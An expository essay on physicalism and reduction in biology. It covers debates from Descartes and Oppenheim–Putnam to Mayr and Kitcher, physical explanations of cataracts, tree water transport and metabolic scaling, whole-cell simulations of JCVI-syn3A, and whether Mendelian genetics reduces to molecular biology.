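# Explaining life at a higher level than physics, and what this means for physicalism

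## What do physicalism and reduction mean when applied to living things?

Physicalism is the view that everything, including living things, either is physical or depends entirely on what is physical. The physical includes energy, forces and spacetime as well as matter. Almost all biologists accept that organisms are physical in this sense. But they explain organisms using terms that physicists don't need, and philosophers have long disagreed about how these explanations relate to those of physics.

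Biologists say that the heart beats in order to circulate the blood. A physicist can describe much of this process, in which muscle fibres shorten, the pressure in a chamber rises, valves open, and fluid moves round a closed circuit. But "in order to" has no counterpart in that description. A beating heart pushes blood and also makes a thumping noise, and in mechanics both are simply effects. Only the biologist identifies pushing blood as what the heart is for. The word "heart" is also awkward for physics, because biologists class an organ as a heart largely by what it does. The word covers both the simple tube that pumps fluid through an insect and the chambered muscle of a mammal.

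People have long disagreed about this statement. William Harvey, who worked out the circulation of the blood in the seventeenth century, compared the heart to a pump and kept Aristotle's talk of purpose. René Descartes wanted to explain the heart without purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism in Biology* (2008), he appealed only to matter in motion, claiming that blood heats up in the heart, expands somewhat like a fermenting liquid, and so produces the heart's movement. His mechanism was wrong, but the aim of explaining living things by matter in motion alone persisted.

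Physicalism about the heart can mean more than one thing. Token physicalism, the modest version, holds that each individual thing or event is physical, so a single beat of one dog's heart is a particular physico-chemical process. Type physicalism identifies the whole kind with a physical kind, so whatever makes all heartbeats heartbeats would be a property that a physicist could specify without using biology. This is hard to believe because one biological kind seems able to take many physical forms (multiple realizability), as the tubular heart of an insect and the muscular heart of a mammal suggest. Token physicalism avoids this problem because it only requires each individual heartbeat to be physical.

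Physicalists also rely on supervenience. Biological properties supervene on physical ones if two cases can never differ biologically without differing physically. An albino mouse and a brown mouse, for example, must differ physically, and they do, in their DNA. Physical differences need not bring biological ones, since two mice can both be brown while differing in countless molecules. The physical difference may also lie outside the animal. Two moths could be identical molecule for molecule and still differ in fitness (roughly, their prospects of surviving and reproducing) because one sits on dark bark and the other on pale. Biological properties therefore supervene on the organism together with its surroundings, and in some cases perhaps its history as well.

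### Three kinds of reduction

None of this determines how biologists should work or what makes an explanation good. Those are separate questions, and the word "reduction" has caused much confusion because people use it for all of them.

Ontological reduction is the claim that an organism consists of nothing but molecules and their interactions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy equates it with supervenience plus token physicalism, and describes it as the default stance among philosophers and biologists today. Methodological reduction is the advice to study the smallest parts first, which would lead a cardiologist to the proteins in the muscle cells. Explanatory reduction is the claim that the theories of a lower-level science can explain the regularities and events that biologists explain, so that chemistry, and in the end physics, could account for everything a physiologist can tell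 us about the heart. The Encyclopedia classes it as a form of epistemic reduction, along with the stricter requirement that biological theories be logically deducible from lower-level ones.

The ontological claim does not imply the methodological advice. Some dangerous disturbances of the heart's rhythm are waves that travel through the tissue. Even if the heart is nothing but molecules, a researcher who looked only at single proteins would never see these waves. The philosopher William Wimsatt has argued more generally that researchers who work only from the bottom up systematically overlook relevant features. The advice does not support the ontological claim either. A vitalist, someone who holds that living things contain a non-physical principle or obey non-physical forces, could follow it fully in the hope of isolating whatever chemistry could not explain.

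Explanatory reduction is distinct from both. Ernest Nagel, whose 1961 book set the terms for later debate about reducing one theory to another, thought that premature attempts at reduction could hold a science back. Someone could therefore expect physics to explain the heart eventually and still advise physiologists not to attempt the reduction yet. And even if physics explained every observation anyone has made of organisms, that would not logically rule out something non-physical that has no effects, though nobody would have a reason to believe in it.

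The remaining inference, from "organisms are wholly physical" to "physics can explain what biology explains", causes most of the trouble. In *Reduction*, Hüttemann and Love find few if any entailments among the different conceptions of reduction. They also notice that the two sides often argue past each other, because one makes metaphysical arguments based on what we could in principle learn from a completed science, while philosophers who study explanation look at what scientists manage in practice. A failure in practice might show only that the task is hard, so blocking the inference requires a reason to think that the physical explanation could be missing even in principle.

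### Two ways of being an antireductionist

The philosopher Thomas Nagel, who does not support Ernest Nagel's programme, distinguishes a weaker and a stronger form of antireductionism, and this distinction is central to the subject. Nagel (1998), in *Reductionism and Antireductionism*, calls the weaker form epistemological antireductionism. It holds that particle physics may explain everything, but our minds are too limited to grasp the explanation. Nobody could follow a subatomic account of a pianist's fingers during a Beethoven sonata, or of a rise in Australia's kangaroo population, and such an account would not tell us what we wanted to know about the music or the ecology. Hardly anyone disputes this, and even a thoroughgoing reductionist can accept it.

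Ontological antireductionism is the claim that some phenomena have no physical explanation, so even a mind without limits could not find one. The form that interests Nagel is compatible with organisms being physical, although the label can suggest otherwise. He sets aside dualism and vitalism and assumes that everything from stars to organisms consists of the same constituents, which obey universal laws. One can accept this view along with ontological reduction, because ontological reduction concerns what organisms consist of, not whether the laws of their constituents explain everything about them.

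Nagel distinguishes a particular event from its type to explain how every event could have a physical explanation while some facts have only a higher-level one. Physics might explain why exactly this chemical event occurred in a pianist's hand. But someone who asks why the pianist hit those notes wants to know what circumstances would have led to the same notes even if the molecules had been arranged a little differently. Explaining that takes principles about types. If a type has no general description in physical terms, nobody can use physics to derive the principles that govern it, even though each instance has its own physical explanation.

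Nagel notes that wanting an explanation of a type does not guarantee that there is one. A father who asks why all three of his sons died in a war may have to settle for a separate explanation of each death.

Nagel takes a reductionist reply seriously. He considers the "shift" position on a typewriter, which a designer defines by its function of making the keys print capital letters. In an old manual machine a lever raises the carriage, while in an IBM Selectric a ball turns through 180 degrees. No single physical property corresponds to "shift", but this is not a deep fact about nature, because people built the machines using the physical properties of the parts. A reductionist will treat wings and eyes in the same way. Natural selection assembled them from options that physics and chemistry made available, so although we may find talk of function indispensable, "the real causality is physical,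 not functional".

Nagel does not accept this as it stands. He wants specific reasons for thinking that basic physics explains how organisms work and makes the appearance of self-replicating systems likely, or at least not wildly improbable. He concludes that we do not know how far reduction can go. In the discussion after the paper, the physiologist Denis Noble questioned the distinction itself. He asked whether accepting types that the lower level cannot refer to already means admitting that something exists at the higher level. Nagel replied that typewriters in shift position "are not real aspects of the causal order", and that not every true description has the kind of reality science is after. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether "wing" and "gene" are convenient groupings, like "shift", or mark real divisions in nature.

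### From the unity of science to the autonomy of biology

Philosophers did not always keep these positions apart. The most systematic case for explanatory reduction was Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam's *Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis* (1958), which sorted the objects of science into six levels: elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, multicellular living things and social groups. They called a science micro-reduced when a second science, which studies the parts of the first's objects, explains every observation that the first explains and is at least as well systematized. Micro-reductions can be chained, so if neurons explain the laws of psychology, biochemistry explains neurons and atomic physics explains biochemistry, then psychology has in principle reduced to atomic physics. Oppenheim and Putnam admitted that deriving one person's behaviour directly from particles would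 remain "hopelessly impractical".

Oppenheim and Putnam also ruled out trivial explanations by giving each level a fixed list of predicates. For elementary particles, the list includes position in space and time, mass-energy and electric charge. Without this rule, someone could "explain" why water is transparent by inventing a property called Tran, defined as being an atom of a transparent substance, and saying that the atoms in water have it. The rule also stops anyone from adding "is for circulating the blood" to the vocabulary of physics and claiming to have explained the heart.

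Oppenheim and Putnam's best biological evidence was Watson and Crick's recent model of DNA, which had given chemists a way to understand how cells copy hereditary information and use it to build proteins. They presented the unity of science as an empirical hypothesis that might turn out false, and they complained, fairly, that believers in "vital forces" had never derived a testable prediction from them. The weakness is in their definition of reduction, which assumes that the higher and lower sciences share an observational vocabulary. Whether a physicist has the words to report that a heart is circulating blood, as opposed to moving it, is part of what the two sides disagree about. According to Hüttemann and Love, philosophers spent much of the next three decades separating assumptions that this programme had combined, including that reduction is always a relation between theories and that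 it always takes the form of a logical derivation.

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart reached a reductionist conclusion by a different argument. Oppenheim and Putnam hoped to reduce biological theories, whereas Smart, in *Can Biology Be an Exact Science?* (1959), denied that biology has any strict laws of its own. His example is the generalisation that albino mice breed true. If "mouse" means a member of a certain branch of the evolutionary tree, the statement tacitly refers to Earth, and a law of nature should not refer to a particular planet. If "mouse" is instead defined by a list of properties, with no reference to ancestry, the generalisation is probably false, because in a universe this large there are very likely albino creatures somewhere that fit the list and do not breed true.

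Smart compared the biologist to a radio engineer, who has no special laws of radios and uses physics to explain why a set with a given wiring diagram behaves as it does. On this view, biology is "physics and chemistry plus natural history". Smart returned to the relation between biology and physics in a chapter of *Philosophy and Scientific Realism* (1963). Kim (2012), in *Against Laws in the Special Sciences*, extended the argument to every science except fundamental physics, adding that these sciences are no less scientific for lacking laws. Even on Smart's view, though, biologists need natural history to identify something as a heart or a valve, and they do not derive that description from physics.

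Francis Crick wrote in *Of Molecules and Men* (1966) that the aim of modern biology is "to explain all biology in terms of physics and chemistry". The theologian John Haught quotes this sentence in *Matter and Life* in order to dispute it, and a note by the US National Library of Medicine on Crick's correspondence records one major exception, evolution by natural selection. Crick's chief target in his own book was vitalism, but an argument against vitalism establishes only ontological reduction. Someone who rejects vital forces still needs a separate argument that physics can explain what a heart is for.

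The best-known reply came from the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr. In *Is Biology an autonomous Science?*, a 1988 book chapter, he granted that no process in an organism conflicts with a physico-chemical explanation at the level of atoms and molecules. But he denied that the lowest-level components explain everything that happens at higher levels, or that biological theories are special cases of physical ones. Describing a male animal's courtship as locomotion and energy turnover, for example, leaves out its role in reproduction. Mayr put particular weight on history. Organisms carry a genetic programme that natural selection has shaped over some three billion years, and nothing inanimate has anything comparable except machines that people make. A river smooths a pebble without making it better adapted to the river bed, whereas a snowshoe hare's feet are adaptations that keep it from sinking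 into snow.

Mayr's arguments do not all support the same conclusion. He points out that it would be futile to explain the flow of air over an aeroplane wing in terms of elementary particles. That is true, but the futility is epistemological, and nobody takes it to show that aerodynamics lies beyond physics. Elsewhere in the chapter he claims that the characteristics of a living system cannot be deduced, "even in theory", from complete knowledge of its components. This is ontological antireductionism, which the aeroplane example does not support. The history of selection is a more promising basis for it, but Mayr mostly asserts rather than argues that physics could not in principle take account of that history.

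Both camps rejected vitalism. Mayr thought that no living biologist would want to be called a vitalist, though he saw remnants of the idea in a few colleagues. He quoted the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson's 1964 remark that needing principles beyond those of physics "does not imply a dualistic or vitalistic view of nature". The remaining disagreement is about explanation, and about what would follow if some biological explanations proved irreplaceable. Even there the two sides agree on more than the old slogans suggest. In *Physical Explanation and the Autonomy of Biology* (2025), Hermida and Ladyman separate five claims made under the name of autonomy. They consider three of them correct and almost universally accepted: that biology is a science in its own right, that its methods are distinct, and that it does not reduce to physics. They reject the other two, that only biological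 explanations are adequate for living things and that physical laws are irrelevant to explaining them.

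## What can physics explain about organisms directly?

Physics alone explains some facts about organisms. Hermida and Ladyman use two of them, an inherited cataract and the rise of water in trees, to reject the two strongest claims for the autonomy of biology. Their five theses first need to be stated more exactly, because it is easy to accept a modest one and then assume a strong one.

### Five theses about autonomy

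Scientific status is the thesis that biology is a genuine science. Smart doubted this because biologists seemed to generalise only about one planet. Hermida and Ladyman answer that at least some biological theories, notably natural selection, should hold wherever there is life. Methodological distinctness is the thesis that biology has its own concepts, methods and problems. Organisms store information about their ancestry, and they vary so much that even clones raised in the same environment differ in temperament and lifespan. Hermida and Ladyman treat such differences between biology and other sciences as matters of degree, since geologists and cosmologists also reconstruct history.

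Explanatory irreducibility is the thesis that physics cannot replace biology's explanations. The usual arguments for it are that physics has no counterpart to the biological concept of function, that one biological kind can take many physical forms, and that biologists explain traits by how they evolved as well as by how they work now. Hermida and Ladyman accept the thesis and the first two arguments.

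Hermida and Ladyman reject the thesis of the irrelevance of physical laws, which holds that such laws play no part in biological explanation. Mayr supported it by remarking that disturbances among elementary particles do not ordinarily affect organisms. But that equates physics with particle physics, and a skeleton is as much a physical object as an electron. Hermida and Ladyman borrow an example from the biologist Michael Ghiselin, in which a palaeontologist wants to know what an extinct cephalopod, an early relative of squid and octopuses, ate. All living cephalopods are carnivores, but the early ones might not have been, so the palaeontologist has to use mechanics to work out what the animal's shell and mouthparts could have done.

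The primacy of biological explanation is the thesis that biological phenomena must have biological explanations. Few people defend it outright, though the philosopher John Dupré wrote in 1993 that biological phenomena "must be explained in terms of biological laws and principles". Photosynthesis is a counterexample, since the only correct account of how plants make sugar is chemical and describes the transfer of electrons. One counterexample is enough to refute the thesis, but it doesn't show how many biological phenomena are like photosynthesis.

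Hermida and Ladyman can consistently accept irreducibility and insist on physical explanations because they distinguish two things that philosophers call explanatory reduction. One is replacing all of a theory's explanations with another theory's, as when physicists recover thermodynamics from the statistics of molecules. The other is explaining a whole by its parts and their interactions. An entomologist does this, without using any physics, when tracing the coordination of an ant colony to the behaviour of single ants. Even if biology cannot be reduced in the first sense, it can still contain many explanations by parts, some of them physical.

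### A cataract caused by solubility

The lens of the eye is packed with proteins, and it stays clear as long as they stay dissolved. Some children inherit a mutation in one of these proteins, human γD-crystallin, that replaces a single amino acid, the proline at position 23, with threonine, and they develop cataracts.

The mutation changes the protein's solubility, but spectroscopic measurements show no major change in its shape. The normal protein becomes more soluble as it warms, while the mutant becomes less soluble. At body temperature, much less of the mutant can stay in solution, and the rest clumps together and scatters light. The clumps dissolve again on cooling, so no permanent chemical bonds hold them together.

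McManus, Lomakin and colleagues (2007), in *Altered phase diagram due to a single point mutation in human γD-crystallin*, worked out the energies involved. The disease mutant dissolves too poorly for most of the measurements, so they mainly studied a close relative with valine at position 23, which shows the same reversal. Their analysis starts from the energy Δμ needed to move one molecule from the solid into solution. In a dilute solution, the fraction φ of the volume that dissolved protein can occupy obeys

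ln φ = −Δμ / kT

where T is the absolute temperature and kT is roughly the energy of random thermal motion. In the normal protein Δμ falls as the temperature rises, so more dissolves. In the mutants Δμ rises steeply enough to outweigh the growth of kT, so less dissolves. The normal protein and the valine mutant are about equally soluble at 25°C, but the fitted equation makes the mutant only about a fifth as soluble at 37°C. The disease mutant is worse even at 25°C. Its Δμ is higher than normal by about 2.4 kT, and because solubility depends exponentially on energy, that small difference cuts it by a factor of e^2.4, or about 11.

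The mutation barely changed the behaviour of the liquid, including the temperature at which the solution separates into a dense and a dilute liquid. If the molecules attracted one another equally on all sides, a stronger attraction would have affected the liquid as well as the solid. McManus and colleagues therefore inferred that the attraction acts at particular spots on each molecule's surface. In solution the molecules tumble, so the effects of the spots average out. With thirty spots, a change of 2.4 kT at one of them alters the average attraction by only about 0.3 per cent. In the solid the molecules sit in fixed orientations, so the altered spot has its full effect.

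This is a physical explanation of a biological fact. Hermida and Ladyman hold that it is the correct one, but add that a phenomenon can have more than one correct explanation, such as a genetic one alongside a physical one. Physics explains why the lens turns cloudy, but the question comes from biology, where a cloudy lens is a defect because lenses are for letting light through. The explanation also stops well short of fundamental physics. McManus and colleagues measured how the binding energy changes with temperature rather than deriving it from the atoms. They left the question of why losing the proline has this effect to molecular simulation.

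### Water under tension

Tall trees lift water from root to crown without a heart. According to the cohesion-tension theory, which Henry Dixon and John Joly put forward in the 1890s, evaporation pulls the water up. Water evaporates from damp cell walls inside the leaf and escapes through pores called stomata. The remaining water draws back into tiny gaps in the walls, where surface tension pulls on the water behind it. Water molecules hold together because the slightly negative oxygen end of one attracts the slightly positive hydrogen ends of others. The pull therefore passes down to the roots through an unbroken column of water in the xylem, a tissue of narrow tubes that dead cells leave behind.

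Supporting a column of water of density ρ and height h against gravity takes a pressure difference of ρgh. For a 100-metre tree this is 1,000 kg/m³ × 9.8 m/s² × 100 m, or about 1 megapascal, nearly ten times atmospheric pressure. Ordinary suction cannot provide this, because the atmosphere can push water up only about 10 metres, even with a perfect vacuum at the top. The water at the top of the tree must therefore be at roughly −0.9 megapascals, under tension like a stretched wire. When the water is moving, friction in the xylem adds to the tension.

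Surface tension can hold such a column only in very small gaps. A gap of radius r withstands a pressure difference of about 2γ/r, where γ is the surface tension of water, about 0.072 newtons per metre. To withstand 1 megapascal, a gap must have a radius below about 0.14 micrometres. A xylem tube 20 micrometres in radius could support less than a metre of water by itself, so the tree depends on the much finer pores in its leaves.

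This calculation does not involve life, and the mechanism works without it. In 2008 the engineers Tobias Wheeler and Abraham Stroock built a "synthetic tree" out of a water-filled gel, and it moved water under tension as a real tree does. Physics alone does not explain why any plant came to be 100 metres tall. Hermida and Ladyman explain this through evolution, in which some plant lineages came under pressure to grow taller. Physics still matters to this explanation, because gravity made growing taller difficult and the attraction between water molecules made it possible.

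### Metabolic rate and body mass

Both of those cases concern one mechanism. Physical explanations of metabolic scaling aim at a regularity that runs across thousands of species. In 1932 the physiologist Max Kleiber found that the resting metabolic rate B of mammals and birds rises with body mass M roughly as

B ∝ M^(3/4)

An animal that weighs 10,000 times as much as a mouse would use about 1,000 times as much energy. If every gram burned energy at the same rate, the animal would use 10,000 times as much. Biologists traditionally expected energy use to grow as the two-thirds power of mass, which would give a factor of about 460, because animals lose heat through their surfaces and surface area grows as the two-thirds power of volume.

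In 1997 the physicist Geoffrey West and the ecologists James Brown and Brian Enquist offered an explanation based on the network that carries supplies round the body. They assumed that the network branches until it reaches every part of the body, that its smallest vessels are the same size in every species, and that evolution has minimised the energy needed for pumping. A simplified version of the derivation follows.

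1. All capillaries are alike and deliver the same flow, so metabolic rate is proportional to their number, N.
2. Each generation of vessels has to serve the whole volume of the body. This makes vessel lengths shrink at each branching in such a way that the length of the largest vessel grows as N^(1/3).
3. When a vessel branches, the total cross-section of its branches equals its own. The cross-section of the whole network therefore grows as N.
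4. The volume of blood is roughly cross-section times length, so it grows as N × N^(1/3) = N^(4/3).
5. Blood volume is proportional to body mass. Hence M ∝ N^(4/3), so N, and with it the metabolic rate, grows as M^(3/4).

The quarter comes from the geometry of filling three-dimensional space with a branching network, and the chemistry of respiration plays no part in it.

Researchers still dispute whether the exponent is 3/4. Craig White and Roger Seymour argued in 2003 that mammals follow 2/3 once researchers correct for body temperature and exclude groups such as ruminants, which seldom reach the fasting state that the measurement requires. Van Savage and colleagues defended 3/4 the following year. In 2010 Tom Kolokotrones and colleagues found that the mammalian data, plotted on logarithmic axes, form a curve that steepens with size, so the fitted exponent depends on which animals a researcher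 includes. Savage, Eric Deeds and Walter Fontana also calculated in 2008 that the theory itself yields exactly 3/4 only for an infinitely large network, and about 0.81 for mammals of realistic size. This explanation is much less secure than the one for trees, but it shows that a physical theory can try to explain a pattern across all mammals while ignoring nearly everything that distinguishes one species from another.

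### Physics at the scale of tissues

A physical explanation does not have to describe molecules. The pressure in the tree depends on the density and height of the water, so any liquid of the same density would need the same support. Much of physics works this way. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, explains how physicists use effective theories, which describe phenomena at one scale, and toy models, which keep only a few variables to find the minimum a phenomenon requires.

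The philosophers Sara Green and Robert Batterman made this point about biology in a 2017 paper on how embryos take shape. As Hermida and Ladyman report, Green and Batterman note that many explanations in biophysics depend on properties above the molecular scale, such as the stiffness of a tissue. Tissue stiffness, the force per unit area needed to stretch the tissue by a given amount, is a property that no single molecule has. It can affect what cells become. In 2006 Adam Engler and colleagues grew human stem cells on gels of different stiffness. Cells on gels as soft as brain began to resemble neurons, while those on stiffer gels began to resemble muscle or bone cells.

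Other explanations instead involve scales smaller than a molecule. Respiration depends on electrons tunnelling through barriers they could not cross under classical physics, and electron spin may help migrating birds navigate. Hermida and Ladyman conclude that researchers have to discover which scale matters in each case.

Physical models can also group things that biologists would otherwise keep apart. McManus and colleagues place the cataract they studied among the "condensation diseases", along with sickle-cell anaemia and Alzheimer's disease, because in each, proteins leave solution and clump together. A later study (abstract reproduced in Proteopedia, an online encyclopedia of protein structures) treated a doubly mutated γD-crystallin as a "patchy particle", a body with sticky areas on its surface. This model leaves out most of the protein's atoms. The protein had two crystal forms,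 one that melts on heating and one that melts on cooling.

This weakens a common argument for biology's autonomy. Biologists are right to ignore most molecular detail, but that does not mean they are ignoring physics. Physicists also leave out lower-level detail, since those who study turbulence do not derive it from quarks, so the practice is not special to biology.

### Simulating a whole cell

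If physics can explain parts of organisms, a further test is to compute a whole one. Researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the J. Craig Venter Institute have come closest with JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium that the institute made by reducing the genome of a natural species, *Mycoplasma mycoides*, to 493 genes. Its DNA is a single loop of about 543,000 base pairs, and it grows and divides in about 105 minutes.

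Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell*, built two versions of a model. The simpler one treated the cell as a well-stirred mixture and followed it through a complete cycle. Of 207 simulated cells, 174 stayed healthy, and the others ran out of a molecule that the cell needs to take up and break down sugar. The other version tracked where the large molecules were, but it took so much computation that they simulated only the first 20 minutes of eight cells. In the model, messenger RNAs, the working copies of genes, had an average lifetime close to the two minutes measured in a related bacterium. These lifetimes followed from the length of each RNA and the time it took to drift to the machinery that breaks it down, rather than being entered as inputs.

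Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, extended the spatial version to the whole cycle, including division. Yates (2026), in *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, reports that each run took about six days of computing and that the simulated cycle's length was, on average, within two minutes of the real one's. The average covers fifty simulated cells, according to ScienceBlog's *Scientists Simulate an Entire Living Cell Growing and Dividing in 4D*. The model does not follow individual atoms, and it leaves out the clusters of ribosomes that read one RNA together, so it slightly underproduces some large proteins.

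Physics supplied the general rules for how molecules diffuse, how reactions occur at random when few molecules are present, and how a long elastic chain such as DNA bends and moves, but most of the particular numbers came from measurement. Thornburg and colleagues took the rates of most reactions from experiments on related organisms, scaled the starting concentrations of small molecules from data on *E. coli*, and took the positions of the ribosomes from electron microscope images of real cells. They used measured protein counts to help set how often the cell copies each gene. In 2022 about a fifth of the protein-coding genes still had no clear function, and the researchers assigned some necessary reactions in the model to unidentified proteins.

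How impressive a match is therefore depends on what went into the model. *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes* (Maytin, Gilbert and Luthey-Schulten, 2026) reports that the simulated cell takes about 45 minutes to copy its DNA. This follows almost directly from the inputs, because two copying machines start from one point and travel in opposite directions round the loop, each covering about 272,000 base pairs at 100 base pairs per second, a speed based on measurements in *Mycoplasma*. The 105-minute cycle is a better test because it depends on many processes at once, although the team also refined the model against experiments during development.

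Something similar applies to the arrangement of the DNA. *Abundant positively-charged proteins underlie JCVI-Syn3A's expanded nucleoid and ribosome distribution* (2026) criticises earlier reconstructions of the cell for putting the ribosomes in their measured places and then threading the DNA through the remaining space. This method guaranteed that the DNA would spread through the whole cell, so the models could not explain why it does. More detailed models also rely on measurement. *Compartment-guided assembly of large-scale molecular models with Bentopy* uses experimental data to set the composition of a model syn3A cell with half the usual diameter, 7,193 proteins and 34,693 small molecules.

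The 2026 model did not separate the two copies of the chromosome on its own, so the team added a fictitious force of about 12 piconewtons to push them apart. Maytin and colleagues then asked whether known proteins called SMC complexes, ring-like machines that pull DNA into loops, could separate the copies instead. In a model of the chromosome alone, with simple growth curves standing in for the rest of the cell, they varied the number of complexes N, their speed v and the time τ that each stays attached. The best predictor of separation was the loop coverage, Nvτ/L, where L is the length of the chromosome. The copies generally separated when it exceeded 1. In the earlier model it had been only 0.18, which is why that model needed the added force.

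The new mechanism also has problems. It worked at 200 to 500 base pairs per second but failed at 100, the speed at which this cell copies its DNA. The two speeds are often similar in bacteria. Most of the simulations also temporarily treated the DNA as three times its real thickness to stop it from collapsing. Maytin and colleagues suggest that this step may make up for electrical repulsion that the model omits.

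These simulations support ontological reduction. The more of a cell's life a model reproduces from molecules and their interactions, the less reason there is to posit a vital principle, and when researchers have found a gap, such as the missing separating force, they have so far looked for a protein to fill it. The simulations provide less evidence for explanatory reduction, because so many of their numbers come from measurements on living cells. An atom-by-atom simulation that started only from the positions of the atoms and the laws of physics would remove that objection and show that physics determines what this cell does.

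Such a simulation would still not explain everything that biologists want explained. A single run shows one cell dividing, but not which of its billions of details mattered. Maytin and colleagues changed the quantities, ran the model again, and found that separation depends on a simple ratio that covers many different molecular histories. A reductionist can fairly reply that number, speed, time and length are all physical quantities, and that the researchers defined separation geometrically, by whether any DNA from the other copy lay within 30 nanometres. The 174 "healthy" cells of 2022 are harder for the reductionist to explain this way. The computer tracked the level of a sugar-processing molecule, and the researchers counted a cell as unhealthy when the molecule ran out because of what a cell has to do to survive.

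The simulations also take the genome as given. Its designers made it by removing genes from a natural bacterium, and the genes they kept came from billions of years of selection. A reductionist could answer that a vast enough simulation would include the bacterium's ancestors, but to learn from it why these genes persisted, someone would have to identify parents, offspring and lineages among the moving molecules.

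## Can the rules of heredity be derived from molecular biology?

Geneticists found rules of heredity decades before anyone knew what genes are made of. Gregor Mendel discovered the first of them by crossing pea plants in the 1850s and 1860s. Between about 1910 and 1930, Thomas Hunt Morgan and his students built on Mendel's work by breeding fruit flies, creating what philosophers call classical genetics. In his Nobel lecture, quoted in The Philosophers' Magazine, Morgan said it made no difference to genetic experiments whether genes were material particles or fictions. Molecular biologists have since found that genes are stretches of DNA and learned how cells copy and use them. If explanatory reduction works anywhere in biology, it should work here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the relation between classical and molecular genetics was the main case in debates about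 reduction among philosophers of biology from the 1970s to the 1990s.

The debate centred on Mendel's rule of independent assortment. Most animals and plants carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent, and the copies can be different versions, called alleles. Suppose a plant has alleles A and a of one gene, and B and b of another. Each of its sex cells (eggs or sperm) receives one allele of each gene. If the rule holds, the combinations AB, Ab, aB and ab are equally likely, because the allele a cell receives of one gene does not affect which it receives of the other.

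### Ernest Nagel's model

Ernest Nagel modelled reduction on physics. To reduce a higher-level theory, a scientist has to deduce its laws from the laws of a lower-level one. If the higher-level laws contain terms that the lower-level theory lacks, the scientist also needs bridge principles that connect the two vocabularies. The standard example is the gas law. Newton's mechanics, applied to N molecules bouncing around in a box of volume V, gives

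PV = (2/3) N E

where P is the pressure and E is the average energy of a molecule's motion. This equation doesn't mention temperature. The bridge principle E = (3/2) kT supplies it, and substituting it gives PV = NkT, the law that chemists had already found by experiment. The deduction is supposed to explain the law as well as recover it.

Real cases rarely fit this model exactly. For example, a physicist has to treat molecules as tiny and ignore the forces between them to derive the ideal gas law. The philosopher Kenneth Schaffner therefore required only that scientists derive a corrected version of the old theory, and in 1969 he claimed that they were doing this for classical genetics. Hull (1972) replied that many empirical and conceptual difficulties stood in the way of any systematic derivation.

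Kitcher (1984), in *1953 and All That*, argued that Schaffner's claim fails all three conditions that even a relaxed version of Nagel's model would impose. Classical genetics would have to contain general laws about how organisms pass on genes, bridge principles would have to connect words such as "gene" to molecular terms, and deriving the laws from molecular biology would have to explain why they hold.

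### How meiosis shuffles genes

Kitcher's preferred explanation comes from cytology, the study of cells. Genes lie along chromosomes, and chromosomes come in matching pairs, with one member from each parent. Meiosis, the form of cell division that makes sex cells, halves the number of chromosomes.

1. The cell copies its DNA, so that each chromosome consists of two identical strands joined together.
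2. Each chromosome lines up with its partner, and the two usually swap matching segments.
3. Protein fibres, known together as the spindle, attach to the pairs from opposite ends of the cell and draw them to the middle. Chance determines which partner faces which end, and it does so separately for each pair.
4. The fibres pull the partners apart and the cell divides, so each new cell has one member of every pair.
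5. Both cells divide again, which separates the joined strands.

As early as 1903, Walter Sutton showed that meiosis explains why a sex cell receives only one of an organism's two copies of each gene (Sterelny and Griffiths 1999, *Sex and Death*). Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes, so chance can sort them in 2²³, or about 8.4 million, ways even if the paired chromosomes swap no segments.

Meiosis also explains where independent assortment fails. Suppose A and B lie on one chromosome and a and b on its partner. If swapping separates the two genes in a fraction r of sex cells, then AB and ab each have frequency (1 − r)/2, while Ab and aB each have frequency r/2. For close neighbours r is near 0, and the alleles are nearly always inherited together. For genes far apart on the chromosome, r is 1/2 and all four combinations have a frequency of 1/4, as they do for genes on different chromosomes.

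### Are there laws to derive?

Kitcher looked for general laws in the main papers and textbooks of classical genetics and found mostly facts about particular organisms, such as the order of genes on a fruit fly's chromosomes. A reductionist can repair Mendel's rule by restricting it to genes on different chromosomes. But Kitcher points out that geneticists have little use for the repaired rule, since they can work out how any pair of genes will be inherited from the way the chromosomes move. Much of their research concerned genes on the same chromosome, which the repaired rule does not cover.

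According to Kitcher, students of genetics learn a way of solving problems. For example, Morgan's collaborators crossed red-eyed female flies with purple-eyed males, and all the offspring had red eyes. A geneticist supposes that one gene is responsible and that its purple allele shows only in flies with two copies of it. On this hypothesis, each offspring received one red and one purple allele, and so has red eyes. If these offspring mate with each other, about a quarter of the next generation should have purple eyes. The same reasoning works for other traits and species once the geneticist changes the hypothesis about the genes.

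Kitcher is right about how geneticists work, but this gives antireductionists little support. Smart had already denied that biology has strict laws, and he was a reductionist. Rosenberg (2001), in *Reductionism in a Historical Science*, treats independent assortment as a report about chromosomes on one planet over a limited time. He concludes that failing to derive it from a deeper theory is not evidence for or against reductionism. Sober (1997) reports John Beatty's related argument that fair meiosis, in which each chromosome of a pair has an even chance of entering a sex cell, is itself a contingent product of evolution. Lange (2004) disagrees with Rosenberg and argues that even a fact about the eyespots of the buckeye butterfly can count as a law of biology. If Lange is wrong, reductionists cannot complete Nagel's derivation, but they can still ask whether molecular biology explains the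 patterns that geneticists observe.

### Which pieces of DNA are genes?

Kitcher then supposes that the laws exist and asks how a molecular biologist would complete the sentence "x is a gene if and only if x is …". Being a piece of DNA is not enough, because most DNA lies outside genes. Length doesn't distinguish genes either, since they vary in length and other stretches of DNA can be just as long. Defining a gene as whatever lies between a signal to start reading DNA and a signal to stop also fails, because a mutation can put extra signals inside a single gene, and the cell does not copy every gene into messenger RNA. Kitcher's example of an uncopied gene is the operator, a stretch of bacterial DNA where a protein attaches and blocks the reading of the genes beside it. Biologists now usually call the operator a regulatory sequence, not a gene, but the genes for ribosomal RNA raise a similar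 problem because the cell never translates them into protein.

Kitcher (1999), in *The Hegemony of Molecular Biology*, adds that defining genes by what they do, for instance as the stretches of genetic material from which cells make proteins, would not help a reductionist. The principles of chemistry apply to molecules according to their structure, so the definition has to be structural too. Even a list of the exact structure of every gene that has ever existed would not be enough, because a law also covers genes that could have existed but never did.

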